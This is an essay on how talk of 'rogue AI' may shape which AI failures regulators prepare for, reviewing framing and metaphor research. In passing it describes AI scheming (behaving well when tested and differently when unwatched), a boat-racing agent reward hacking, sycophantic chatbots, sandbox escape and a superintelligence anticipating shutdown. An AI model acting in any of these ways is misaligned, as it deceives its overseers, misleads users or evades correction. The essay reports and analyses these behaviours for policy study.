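# How talk of rogue AI affects which failures regulators prepare for

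## The claim, the words and the failures they name

"Rogue AI" is an everyday term for an artificial intelligence system that acts against its makers' wishes. Legislators, journalists and AI companies use it. They also say that people may "lose control" of a system, that a system may "escape", and that governments must "steer" AI or fit it with "brakes" or a "kill switch". Some speakers call a program rogue when it does something nobody expected, while others mean that it is working towards a goal of its own. Several of these expressions are anthropomorphic, meaning that they attribute human thoughts, motives or agency to a machine. All of them frame the subject by making some causes, harms and remedies more prominent than others.

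Critics argue that this vocabulary distorts law as well as conversation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that the terms "misdirect public concern, and derail legal and policy frameworks". Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that talk of machine agency leads people to deeply misunderstand the risk and how to address it. According to the Brookings commentary *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), policymakers use human-like terms to describe systems even where no statute contains them, and those descriptions can shape definitions, duties and enforcement.

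The strongest form of the claim is that talk of rogue AI diverts regulators' limited staff, hearing time and technical help. If the failure they picture is a machine that turns on its makers, they will spend those resources on catching and stopping such a machine. They will have less left for systems that cause harm while doing exactly what someone built them or told them to do. A critic can grant that rogue AI is a real danger and still hold that it takes up more than its share of these resources.

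Critics often make a separate complaint alongside this one, as Higgins and Brookings both do, that the word "rogue" shifts blame from the company that built the machine to the machine itself. That complaint is about who is held responsible for a failure, and it could be true even if regulators prepared for each failure exactly as much as they should.

### The failures

Researchers call several of the failures in this dispute "misalignment", a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what its developers or users intend.

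Scheming is a more dramatic failure, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that differs from the one it appears to serve. An employee would be scheming in this sense if they followed every rule during probation while planning to break them afterwards. The worry is that an AI system might likewise behave well when tested and change its behavior once nobody is watching.

Misspecification is a less dramatic failure, in which a goal, reward or instruction doesn't capture what its designers wanted and the system carries it out anyway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the stock example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a real case, in which healthcare software picked out patients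 who might need extra care, relying partly on their recent healthcare costs as a sign of how ill they were. The software neither malfunctioned nor turned against its users. But because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, it gave a white patient and a considerably sicker Black patient the same risk level, and it identified fewer than half of the Black patients it should have.

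Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that developers train or test with, without doing the intended task. Pupils do it when they learn to pass an exam without learning the subject. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a spot where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, but it collected more points than it would have by racing. The circling was a reward hack that exploited a fault in the points system, and that fault was an example of the closely related failure called misspecification.

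Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. For example, a chatbot might call a weak business plan brilliant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a research review, reports that sycophancy appears in several of the language models behind chatbots, and that training on people's preferences may reinforce it. The review cites experiments indicating that flattering output can sway decisions and entrench misconceptions. Users harmed this way may well be pleased with the service, so they are unlikely to complain.

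In cases of misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her parents for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, treats misuse as a separate category. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the category ranges from faked audio and images for fraud or extortion to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In all these cases, the system obeys someone who intends harm. A second commentary from Brookings builds on this to argue more generally that AI obedience may be more dangerous than AI rebellion, because destruction that follows from "optimization logic" is as real as destruction from malice.

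### What each word presupposes

The word "rogue" implies a loyal member who deserts and breaks rules, such as an agent who betrays an agency or a trader who exceeds a bank's trading limits. Higgins therefore objects that people now apply it to unexpected actions that nobody had restricted. The remedy for desertion is to watch for signs of disloyalty, then catch and disable the deserter. That remedy suits the healthcare software badly, because the software never had the goal its makers wanted, and the fix was up to whoever chose costs as a measure. People began openly disputing the word in 2026, when Ahmed's *‘Going rogue’* asked whether to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advised reporters against doing so.

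The phrase "losing control" implies that people had control and then, at some moment, lost it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the objection that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. The paper itself criticizes even authors who discuss loss of control at length for not first establishing what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires some capacity to choose and revise goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires enough power and speed to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose own goals fit the larger ones. Any of these can weaken by degrees. By this definition, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain), even if the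 AI gains none. The paper adds that such losses have been possible for a long time.

Other definitions are much narrower. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only systems that "operate outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a distinction between local control, which belongs to the people legally responsible for a system, and general control, which is lost only when no human can control it. If a criminal gang steals a model and runs it, local control is lost but general control is not, and this is also plainly misuse. The law has no single definition either, although *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice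 for general-purpose AI both name loss of control.

The phrase "losing control" suggests that the remedy is to keep control, through monitoring, means of intervention and plans for recovery. How many failures this covers depends on how loss of control is defined. The healthcare software would not count under the narrow definition, since its owners could switch it off at any time. Writers often confuse the control problem with the alignment problem. The software also shows why *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for separating them, since a system can be fully under control and still serve a badly chosen goal.

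"Steering", "brakes" and "kill switch" imply a vehicle that responds to a driver who knows the destination. "Steering" suggests better guidance, "brakes" a slower pace or a pause, and "kill switch" an emergency stop. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, relied on this picture in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues, who quote him, reply that a superintelligent system would probably anticipate the attempt, and they add that Schmidt later grew more worried himself, mainly about malicious use. A kill switch also helps only after somebody notices a problem, and an AI that flatters its users or pursues a badly chosen target seems to be working normally. Better steering doesn't help when the target is badly chosen, as in the story of Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

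"Escape" implies a prison that used to hold and an inmate who wants to get out. In software, the prison corresponds to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which developers test a program. Sinha lists "sandbox breakouts" among the metaphors in coverage of AI incidents in 2026. The word suggests stronger containment through isolation, limits on access and better computer security. This is sound advice for a system that gets out of its test environment, whether or not the system has motives. It doesn't address the harm a product does in ordinary use after a company has deliberately released it.

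Brookings recommends that lawmakers replace human-like vocabulary with operational verbs, so that systems "detect", "classify", "rank" and "score", and only people and institutions "decide". This could clarify who owes which duty. It might do little to change which failures the law covers, because a drafter can also describe a test for hidden goals in operational language.

### The 2023 chapter on "rogue AIs"

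The phrase also has a technical history, which complicates the contrast that critics draw. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, divided catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organisational accidents, and "rogue AIs". They explained that they used imagery, stories and a simplified style because they were writing for a wide audience. They defined rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". This definition does not depend on loyalty or desertion, though a later passage describes "an originally loyal agent" that takes up a new goal. They soon use the other metaphors too, describing people's inability to "steer" a system more intelligent than they are as a "loss of control".

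The chapter on rogue AI surprisingly includes failures that critics now think the word "rogue" leaves out. Its first section covers "proxy gaming", a term that includes both misspecification and reward hacking. The examples are the healthcare software, the racing boat and the bounty that French officials in Hanoi paid on rat tails in 1902, which led residents to cut off the tails and leave the rats alive. Sections on goal drift, power-seeking and deception follow. The one on deception describes sycophancy without naming it: people reward AI systems for saying what people think is right, so they sometimes reward falsehoods they already believe. The chapter's opening example, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, is at least partly a story about misuse, because Tay began writing hateful tweets in less than a day after picking up the language from internet trolls.

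As well as a struggle with a superintelligent adversary, the paper describes "less violent losses of control", in which people gradually cede decisions to groups of AI systems that start behaving in unintended ways only years or decades later. There is no clear moment when a system breaks away, and by the time its behavior changes, people may be unable to take those decisions back.

In this usage, a badly specified goal is one of the ways to get a rogue AI, so attention to one does not come at the expense of the other. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, deny that recent incidents show rogue AI, but they trace the fear of it to a similar problem, a system that executes a benign request so literally that it would use any means, however ruinous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what listeners understand by "rogue". Legislators who hear the word and think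 of mutiny may be evidence for the critics, but those who think of badly chosen targets are not. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on readers, used a condensed version of the 2023 text as its "Doomsday" reading.

### What must be true for the claim to hold

The vocabulary of rogue AI has unbalanced the law only if all of the following are true, and each requires its own evidence.

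1. The words change beliefs. People who read that a system "went rogue" must come away with different views about which failures are likely or serious than people who read a plain account of the same event. If worried people simply reach for the word, the causation runs the other way.
2. The beliefs reach officials' agendas. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems come to receive officials' attention and others do not. Public beliefs may never get that far, since officials also listen to lobbyists and their own staff, and react to the latest disaster.
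3. The agendas reach legal text. Many hearings lead to no bill, and many bills die.
4. The text is out of proportion to some benchmark, meaning an independent ranking of risks against which one can judge regulators' priorities too heavy or too light.

The claim that regulators neglect other risks also depends on substitution, meaning that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. If concern about rogue systems rises together with concern about fraud or flattery, the law may contain many rules on rogue systems without having few on the others.

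Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader version of this point, which they call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and, if so, whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported, chiefly because the evidence suggests that attention to present harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, alongside the talk of extinction. They add that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum", since a rule aimed at present systems, for example, may also lower future risk, but they concede that some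 trade-offs are real. Their evidence runs only to 2024, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful systems.

Freire and colleagues regard the question as contested. They distinguish what individuals worry about from institutional agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention, and consider the question open for the latter. This seems right, because a committee with ten hearing days cannot add an eleventh as easily as a reader can add a new worry without giving up an old one.

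### Benchmarks

A failure can be "overweight" only relative to a benchmark. The simplest measure divides the failure's share of regulators' attention by its share of the benchmark, and a result above one means it is overweight. Attention is hard to measure, but people disagree mainly about which benchmark to use.

One option is to have experts rank the dangers. Experts can weigh dangers that have not yet occurred, but they disagree sharply. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI researchers, assess the risks so differently that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. A survey of expert knowledge also does not necessarily rank the dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 26 pages to malicious use, eight to loss of control and five to reliability, but these page counts should not be read as measures of each risk's importance.

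Incident records document harms that have happened, but only those that somebody noticed and reported, so they are more likely to include fraud than flattery by an AI system. A raw count also gives a small scam the same weight as a large disaster. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) considers OECD incident records alongside model evaluations and expert assessments. It finds that misuse and crime, threats to the integrity of information, and risks to critical systems are already more pronounced than other dangers. On that evidence, a regulator who thought mainly about loss of control would appear to be giving these risks far too little attention.

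The remaining candidate is expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. If a failure would kill ten million people, its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year at a yearly probability of one in a thousand, but only ten at one in a million. The higher figure would justify a great deal of law and the lower one very little, and incident records can't settle which is right for an event that has not happened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for most components of loss of control. It does not conclude that governments may ignore the subject, because they have to act on incomplete information when one kind of mistake could be much worse than the other. It recommends better measurement, to guard against both overreaction and inaction, and separate frameworks for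 misuse and loss of control.

Legislators need to know how much of the expected harm a law could prevent, as well as how large that harm is. A modest danger that a cheap rule would remove may deserve more legislation than a larger one that no rule would reduce.

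## Why wording might change what regulators prepare for

The argument that words such as "rogue" change regulation relies heavily on older research into how people take in news and judge danger. Psychologists and communication scholars did that research on diseases, wars and causes of death, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. Legal scholars add examples of technologies for which early metaphors seem to have influenced the rules.

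### What a word could do to a reader

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that scholars used the term "framing" loosely. He defined it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgment or remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news, in which reporters treated a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression as atheistic, and endorsed American support for the other side.

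The phrase "went rogue" can convey a problem, a culprit, a moral judgment and a remedy, because it makes people think of a deserter. A headline about the same event might instead report that a company tested its software carelessly. Readers would then see the test as the problem and a rule about testing as the obvious remedy.

Entman's main evidence that wording matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. When the certain option was instead described as "400 people will die", only 22% chose it, although the outcome was the same.

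That result transfers only partly to AI. The two descriptions of the disease program were logically equivalent, so only the wording could explain the switch. But "the system went rogue" and "the system malfunctioned" make different claims about what happened, so someone who worries more after reading the first may be responding sensibly to what looks like information. If the claim is false, the problem is misinformation, which is a simpler fault than framing.

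Frames can also affect policy by what they leave out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman writes, American coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions probably followed by war. The frame left out negotiation between the two countries, so that option was unlikely to influence policy. A debate about whether to pause AI or fit it with a kill switch could similarly leave out rules about what companies may train a chatbot to maximize.

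Vivid words might also make a danger seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one study they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place.

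The shortcut applies to imagined events too. *Judgement under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes people judging how plausible a development is by the availability of "instances or scenarios". Nobody can remember a real AI takeover, but many people have seen one in a film, while few could describe a film about a hospital that chose the wrong measure of illness.

*Availability*, a Read the Sequences essay on the heuristic, describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues that found errors of this kind in judgments about causes of death. Participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease did, but disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. One likely reason is that people talk more about murders.

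On this theory, regulators would neglect badly specified goals, and perhaps flattery, because neither makes a memorable story. The theory gives much less reason to expect them to neglect misuse, because a cloned voice begging a parent for money or a terrorist with a new virus is easy to picture. Availability would push misuse up the agenda too, though critics often list it among the failures that "rogue" crowds out. Tversky and Kahneman also point out that the shortcut is usually a fair guide, since frequent events are generally easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as a film or a striking phrase, makes examples memorable.

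People can also mind one danger far more than another that they consider equally likely. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviewed research in which people described and rated hazards. Hazards that seemed uncontrollable also tended to seem catastrophic and fatal, and Slovic called this group of qualities "dread risk". The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, contrasts a plane crash, which kills many people suddenly in one place, with heart disease, which kills far more people one at a time. It adds that people tend to be more afraid of risks they find hard to understand.

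"Loss of control" comes close to naming one of the qualities Slovic linked to dread, so the phrase could plausibly arouse it. But a machine that might kill millions would frighten people whatever it was called, and availability also depends largely on the event people picture. Replacing "rogue" with a drier word might therefore do little. Dread is also not always a mistake, because it is reasonable to care especially about irreversible disasters.

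### From alarm to the agenda

Agenda-setting theory offers one explanation of how what the public reads could influence officials. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it in the United States in 1968 and published the results in 1972. McCombs explains in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that people learn from the news both facts about a topic and how much importance to attach to it. They judge its importance by the lead story, the size of a headline or the opening item of a broadcast.

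Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how this research later expanded from the prominence of whole issues to that of their attributes, which brought it closer to framing. A run of stories about rogue systems might simply put AI on the agenda, which could help anyone who wants rules on fraud or flattery. Or it might make rebellion the attribute of AI that people notice most, and only this second effect supports the critics.

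Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects. They proposed a framework that links technical assessments of a hazard with its psychological, social and cultural setting. An AI incident could follow this pattern if it did little damage but led to alarming headlines, calls from voters and then a hearing. The framework helps explain such a sequence, but it does not show how often this happens or whether a calmer headline would have stopped it.

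### From the agenda to the law

The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *AI is Like…*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes five stages at which metaphors can affect technology policy.

Wording can influence a technology as early as its invention. Some scholars argue that the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its own model. At the research stage, a term attracts some disciplines to a technology and not others, so it affects which risks researchers study. "Rogue" would presumably appeal more to security specialists than to people who audit hospital software.

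At the third stage, metaphors affect the regulatory agenda. Campaigners had some success against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by stressing the gruesome injuries these weapons cause. Yet Maas reports that this kind of framing did less for the campaign against "killer robots", so a frightening name evidently doesn't guarantee a law.

The fourth stage is policymaking, where a metaphor makes some problems and remedies more prominent. If officials think of AI as a "product", they will apply product safety law, which may miss harms to fundamental rights or risks that arise during development. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime described as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to responses like those in public health policy. Most of the second group still preferred law and order,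 but by a smaller majority.

The last stage is legislation and the courts. Judges, especially in common-law countries, often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. In copyright suits against the makers of AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems "collage tools", and others replied that they were more like an art inspector taking measurements. Courts in many countries also give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge could read an undefined phrase such as "loss of control" much as a newspaper reader would, even if the engineers who advised on the bill meant something else.

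For over a decade, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas connects this metaphor to a larger military role in cybersecurity, the creation of US Cyber Command, and the way lawyers have applied international law to cyber operations. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, which summarizes Maas's argument, makes the more cautious claim that the rhetoric "helped justify" Cyber Command. That leaves open whether the metaphor gave the military a new ambition or made an existing one seem respectable.

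The other example comes from disputes over search engine censorship in the mid-2000s, when American courts tended to compare search results to a newspaper's editorial. American newspapers are largely free to print and omit what they like, so the comparison favored the search companies. A court that compared search engines to telephone companies might have asked whether search engines had to carry everyone. This is better evidence than the military case because the judges used the analogy in their reasoning.

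Maas also collects 55 analogies for AI itself, including a brain, a slave, a judge, a pollutant, the new electricity and a "blurry JPEG of the web". "Rogue" is not among them, but several would each lead a regulator to prepare for one of the failures in this dispute. The last column is an inference from Maas's descriptions.

| Analogy | What it emphasizes, according to Maas | Failure it would bring to mind |
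|---|---|---|
| God or demon | A force beyond human understanding or control | Loss of control |
| Alien | Inhumanity and deception | Scheming |
| Optimization process | Wrong targets and measures | Misspecification and reward hacking |
| Advisor or therapist | Effects on users' judgment, and whether the advisor is loyal to them | Sycophancy |
| AI hacker | Use by criminals or terrorists | Misuse |

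So the duller failures have metaphors too. Maas does not recommend any one metaphor, and thinks none can be strictly wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He does not think plain definitions are neutral either. He cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. They suggest that defining it this way might lead policymakers to focus on future threats. The finding bears more directly on the critics' claim than anything about lasers or electric cars, but it concerns definitions of AI in general, and the effect on policy is conjecture.

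A poorly chosen term can do lasting damage once it is in a statute. Maas calls the result "governance misspecification", where the term stands in for what legislators care about but later stops matching it. For example, the Outer Space Treaty restricted nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could put them in space without technically putting them in orbit. Similarly, a law that applied only when an AI system escaped its operators' control would not cover the healthcare software.

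Research on the wording of AI statutes is at an early stage. In *Human like or a tool?*, Reed (2025) set out to compare "human-like" and "tool" metaphors in the European Union's AI Act and a 2020 American AI law, but described the work as still in progress.

### Stories that narrow the options

Words usually reach officials as part of a larger story. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three such stories about AI, using Sheila Jasanoff's concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that institutions take up and act on.

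Oldenburg and Papyshev analyzed one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, calls for a global "off switch" for superintelligence development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees technology as the solution to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants the communities that technology harms to help design it and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the visions of the future, values, and views of science in the three texts, as well as beliefs about how much power people have to change course.

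Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three stories treat the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the remedy on offer. Believers in the first story press for central control, and believers in the second reject regulation. Some in the third camp come to think reform is futile, although Oldenburg and Papyshev also call that camp pro-regulation and credit it with informing the EU's AI Act. Each story narrows the range of policies that seem worth discussing. Oldenburg and Papyshev want more attention to harm that has already happened, and note that procedures for complaints and redress are still underdeveloped.

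Three texts are a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the study as a snapshot. It is better evidence of the stories' recommendations than of their influence on governments. They interpret the computing-power threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI as a sign of deterministic thinking, but regulators might also like such a threshold because it is easy to measure. Their British example fits the argument poorly, since the AI Security Institute works on misuse, bias and societal resilience as well as loss of control. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. The study also can't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because someone who expects extinction would want an off switch even if they described the danger in neutral language.

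### Who disappears from the sentence

Much of the criticism of "rogue" is about blame. Brookings objects to the phrase "AI makes a decision" because it merges two events, software producing an output and a person or institution deciding to use it. People also choose the data, the objective and the threshold for action. Brookings suggests that a law could specify which contractor uses which developer's face-matching program, and with what thresholds, instead of saying that "AI verifies identity".

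Sinha makes a similar complaint about "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. Sinha argues that the system predicts plausible text whether it is right or wrong, but the word implies that it normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse. This makes an ongoing weakness of the product sound temporary.

Eryk Salvaggio's essay *The System From Nowhere*, in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, applies the argument to 2026 headlines about OpenAI models that "went rogue". According to Salvaggio, the headlines omit that OpenAI had removed the models' cybersecurity blocks and chosen to test them on a machine with a live network connection. Salvaggio also quotes a signatory of an industry petition who expected AI to be "advancing itself past our control" within a few years, and replies that the signatories are the ones advancing it.

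A legislature could act on this complaint and still neglect the duller failures. For example, it could make developers pay for any damage done by a rogue system, which would make responsibility clear but do nothing about flattery. Conversely, it could address a neglected failure by banning chatbots from flattering users, but not specify who is responsible for preventing it.

The two complaints overlap when a failure consists almost entirely of human decisions, such as choosing healthcare costs as a measure of illness or training a chatbot to please. Anyone who leaves human decisions out of the account will tend to miss such failures but still notice scheming, because the machine appears to be responsible for it. This doesn't explain neglect of misuse, because people discussing misuse usually mention the human culprit first.

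Archer and Suhendra argue that the idea of rogue AI conceals the real risk, which is that language models continue a course of action without being able to recognize when circumstances have made it absurd. Their point isn't about corporate blame, so a regulator could accept it and change its safety tests without changing its mind about who should pay for accidents.

### Reasons for doubt

People may choose their words because of what they already believe. Entman says that communicators' belief systems guide their framing, and that finding a frame in a text does not prove it influenced anyone. A senator who already fears AI has reason to say "rogue", so anyone counting speeches would find the word and the fear together, whichever came first. In the Gulf War example, the narrow frame began with political elites, who had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation. Researchers can separate cause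 from effect by randomly assigning different wordings to similar readers, though this tests readers rather than legislatures.

Headlines probably also have less direct effect on officials than on the public. Entman attributes much of framing's power to most people being neither well informed about politics nor very attentive to it. A legislative committee has staff whose job is to be informed and attentive, and lobbyists also supply it with information. Headlines may still have an indirect effect, because elected officials care what voters are worried about.

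Companies can influence regulation without any talk of rebellion. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques also give companies ways to influence the law. If that is right, changing the vocabulary would leave an important source of corporate influence in place. Legislation can also follow fear of a technology that nobody calls rogue. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a recurring sequence of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT.

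Alarm about one risk can also spread to others. *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026) complains that the excitement over "rogue agents" that September followed a pattern that industry leaders had encouraged for years to their own benefit. But it also welcomes the fact that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation, and points to a bipartisan safety bill, stalled at the time, and to new activity in states and cities. The word "rogue" may therefore have helped companies avoid blame while bringing them more regulatory attention. Whether that attention extended to flattery or badly chosen goals depends on what the legislators did with it.

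## Experiments on how readers respond to wording

The critics' claim holds only if words such as "rogue" change what readers believe. Researchers have run many experiments on whether wording has this effect, using metaphors for political subjects and, more recently, descriptions of AI.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known of these experiments, which Maas cites, is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half read that it was a "virus infecting" it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what they thought Addison should do.

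Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students' advice about crime differed in much the same way. Of those who read about crime as a beast, 74% recommended enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of those who read about it as a virus. The rest of each group recommended reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while the great majority named the statistics.

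In a second experiment, the two versions differed by a single word in the opening sentence, and the gap was almost as large. Of those who read "beast", 71% recommended enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". When people instead wrote down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, the two groups gave almost identical advice.

The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to choose a topic to investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of those who read about a beast chose police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who read about a virus. When it came in the last sentence, it made no difference. They concluded that readers fit later information into the picture they have already formed from the metaphor. By that reasoning, "rogue" should have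 the most effect in a headline.

In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people choose from a list of five policies. They found that the metaphor had an effect, even among people who couldn't remember it. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) worked from this study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* but could not reproduce the effect.

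Steen and colleagues added a version with no metaphor, "Crime is a problem", to tell whether reading the beast metaphor made people favour enforcement more or reading the virus metaphor made them favour it less. They also tested the report without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced either metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their views both before and after they read the report.

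The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. The first three, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, enough for a good chance of finding one. There, 53% of those who read about a beast ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem.

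Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime, whatever the report called it. Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two policy choices were enforcement policies. The Dutch average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards, and the American average from 0.75 to 1.15. This may be partly because the report described a surge in crime and three of the five policies counted as enforcement. Similarly, an article about an AI system that breaks out of a test might raise support for containment however the journalist describes the system.

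*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reported two more experiments in which the metaphors influenced people's reasoning, even though general opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime. The most useful evidence on whether such effects are real is a meta-analysis, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. It included dissertations and conference papers, because journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. On average, metaphors influenced political beliefs and attitudes more than plain language did. Christian Burgers had also worked on the failed replication, so the result is less likely to reflect a prior belief in the effect.

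Brugman and colleagues distinguished metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. A reporter can treat an election as a race through words such as "neck and neck", or through the concept alone, by concentrating on who leads the polls. Concepts had larger effects. If that holds for AI, an editor who replaces "went rogue" with "malfunctioned" but keeps a plot of disobedience, pursuit and capture may have removed the less influential part of the story.

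### Human-like descriptions of AI

Steen and colleagues suggested that people may not need a metaphor to understand crime, and that metaphors might therefore have more influence on less familiar subjects. AI seems to be one such subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and three colleagues, reports an experiment that compared human-like descriptions of AI with plainer ones.

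Hou and her colleagues recruited US residents online between January and May 2026 and excluded people with a background in computer science or AI. Each participant answered a survey, read seven or eight pages about AI and then answered a second survey. The researchers also dropped anyone who correctly answered fewer than seven of the nine questions about the reading, which left 815 people.

The researchers took the main readings from published explainers and articles that they considered neutral about AI. Some participants read about large language models, and others about recommendation systems, which help choose what people see on sites such as YouTube and Netflix. The researchers prepared two versions of each reading and tried to keep the facts the same. The human-like versions used verbs associated with people and presented the system as the one acting. For example, one stated that nobody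 fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". The plainer version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

The surveys covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The researchers calculated thirteen measures from the answers and compared how much each changed among people who read the human-like version and among those who read the plainer one.

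They reported the results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 7 in favor of no effect means the results are seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, those from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong evidence. Unlike an ordinary test of statistical significance, this method can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

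When the researchers pooled the data for the two technologies, the results favored no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The table gives the factors in favor of no effect for the measures most relevant to regulation.

| Measure | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
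| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
| Value of safety testing | 7.96 | 3.08 | 6.09 |
| Effect on society | 8.21 | 6.64 | 5.32 |

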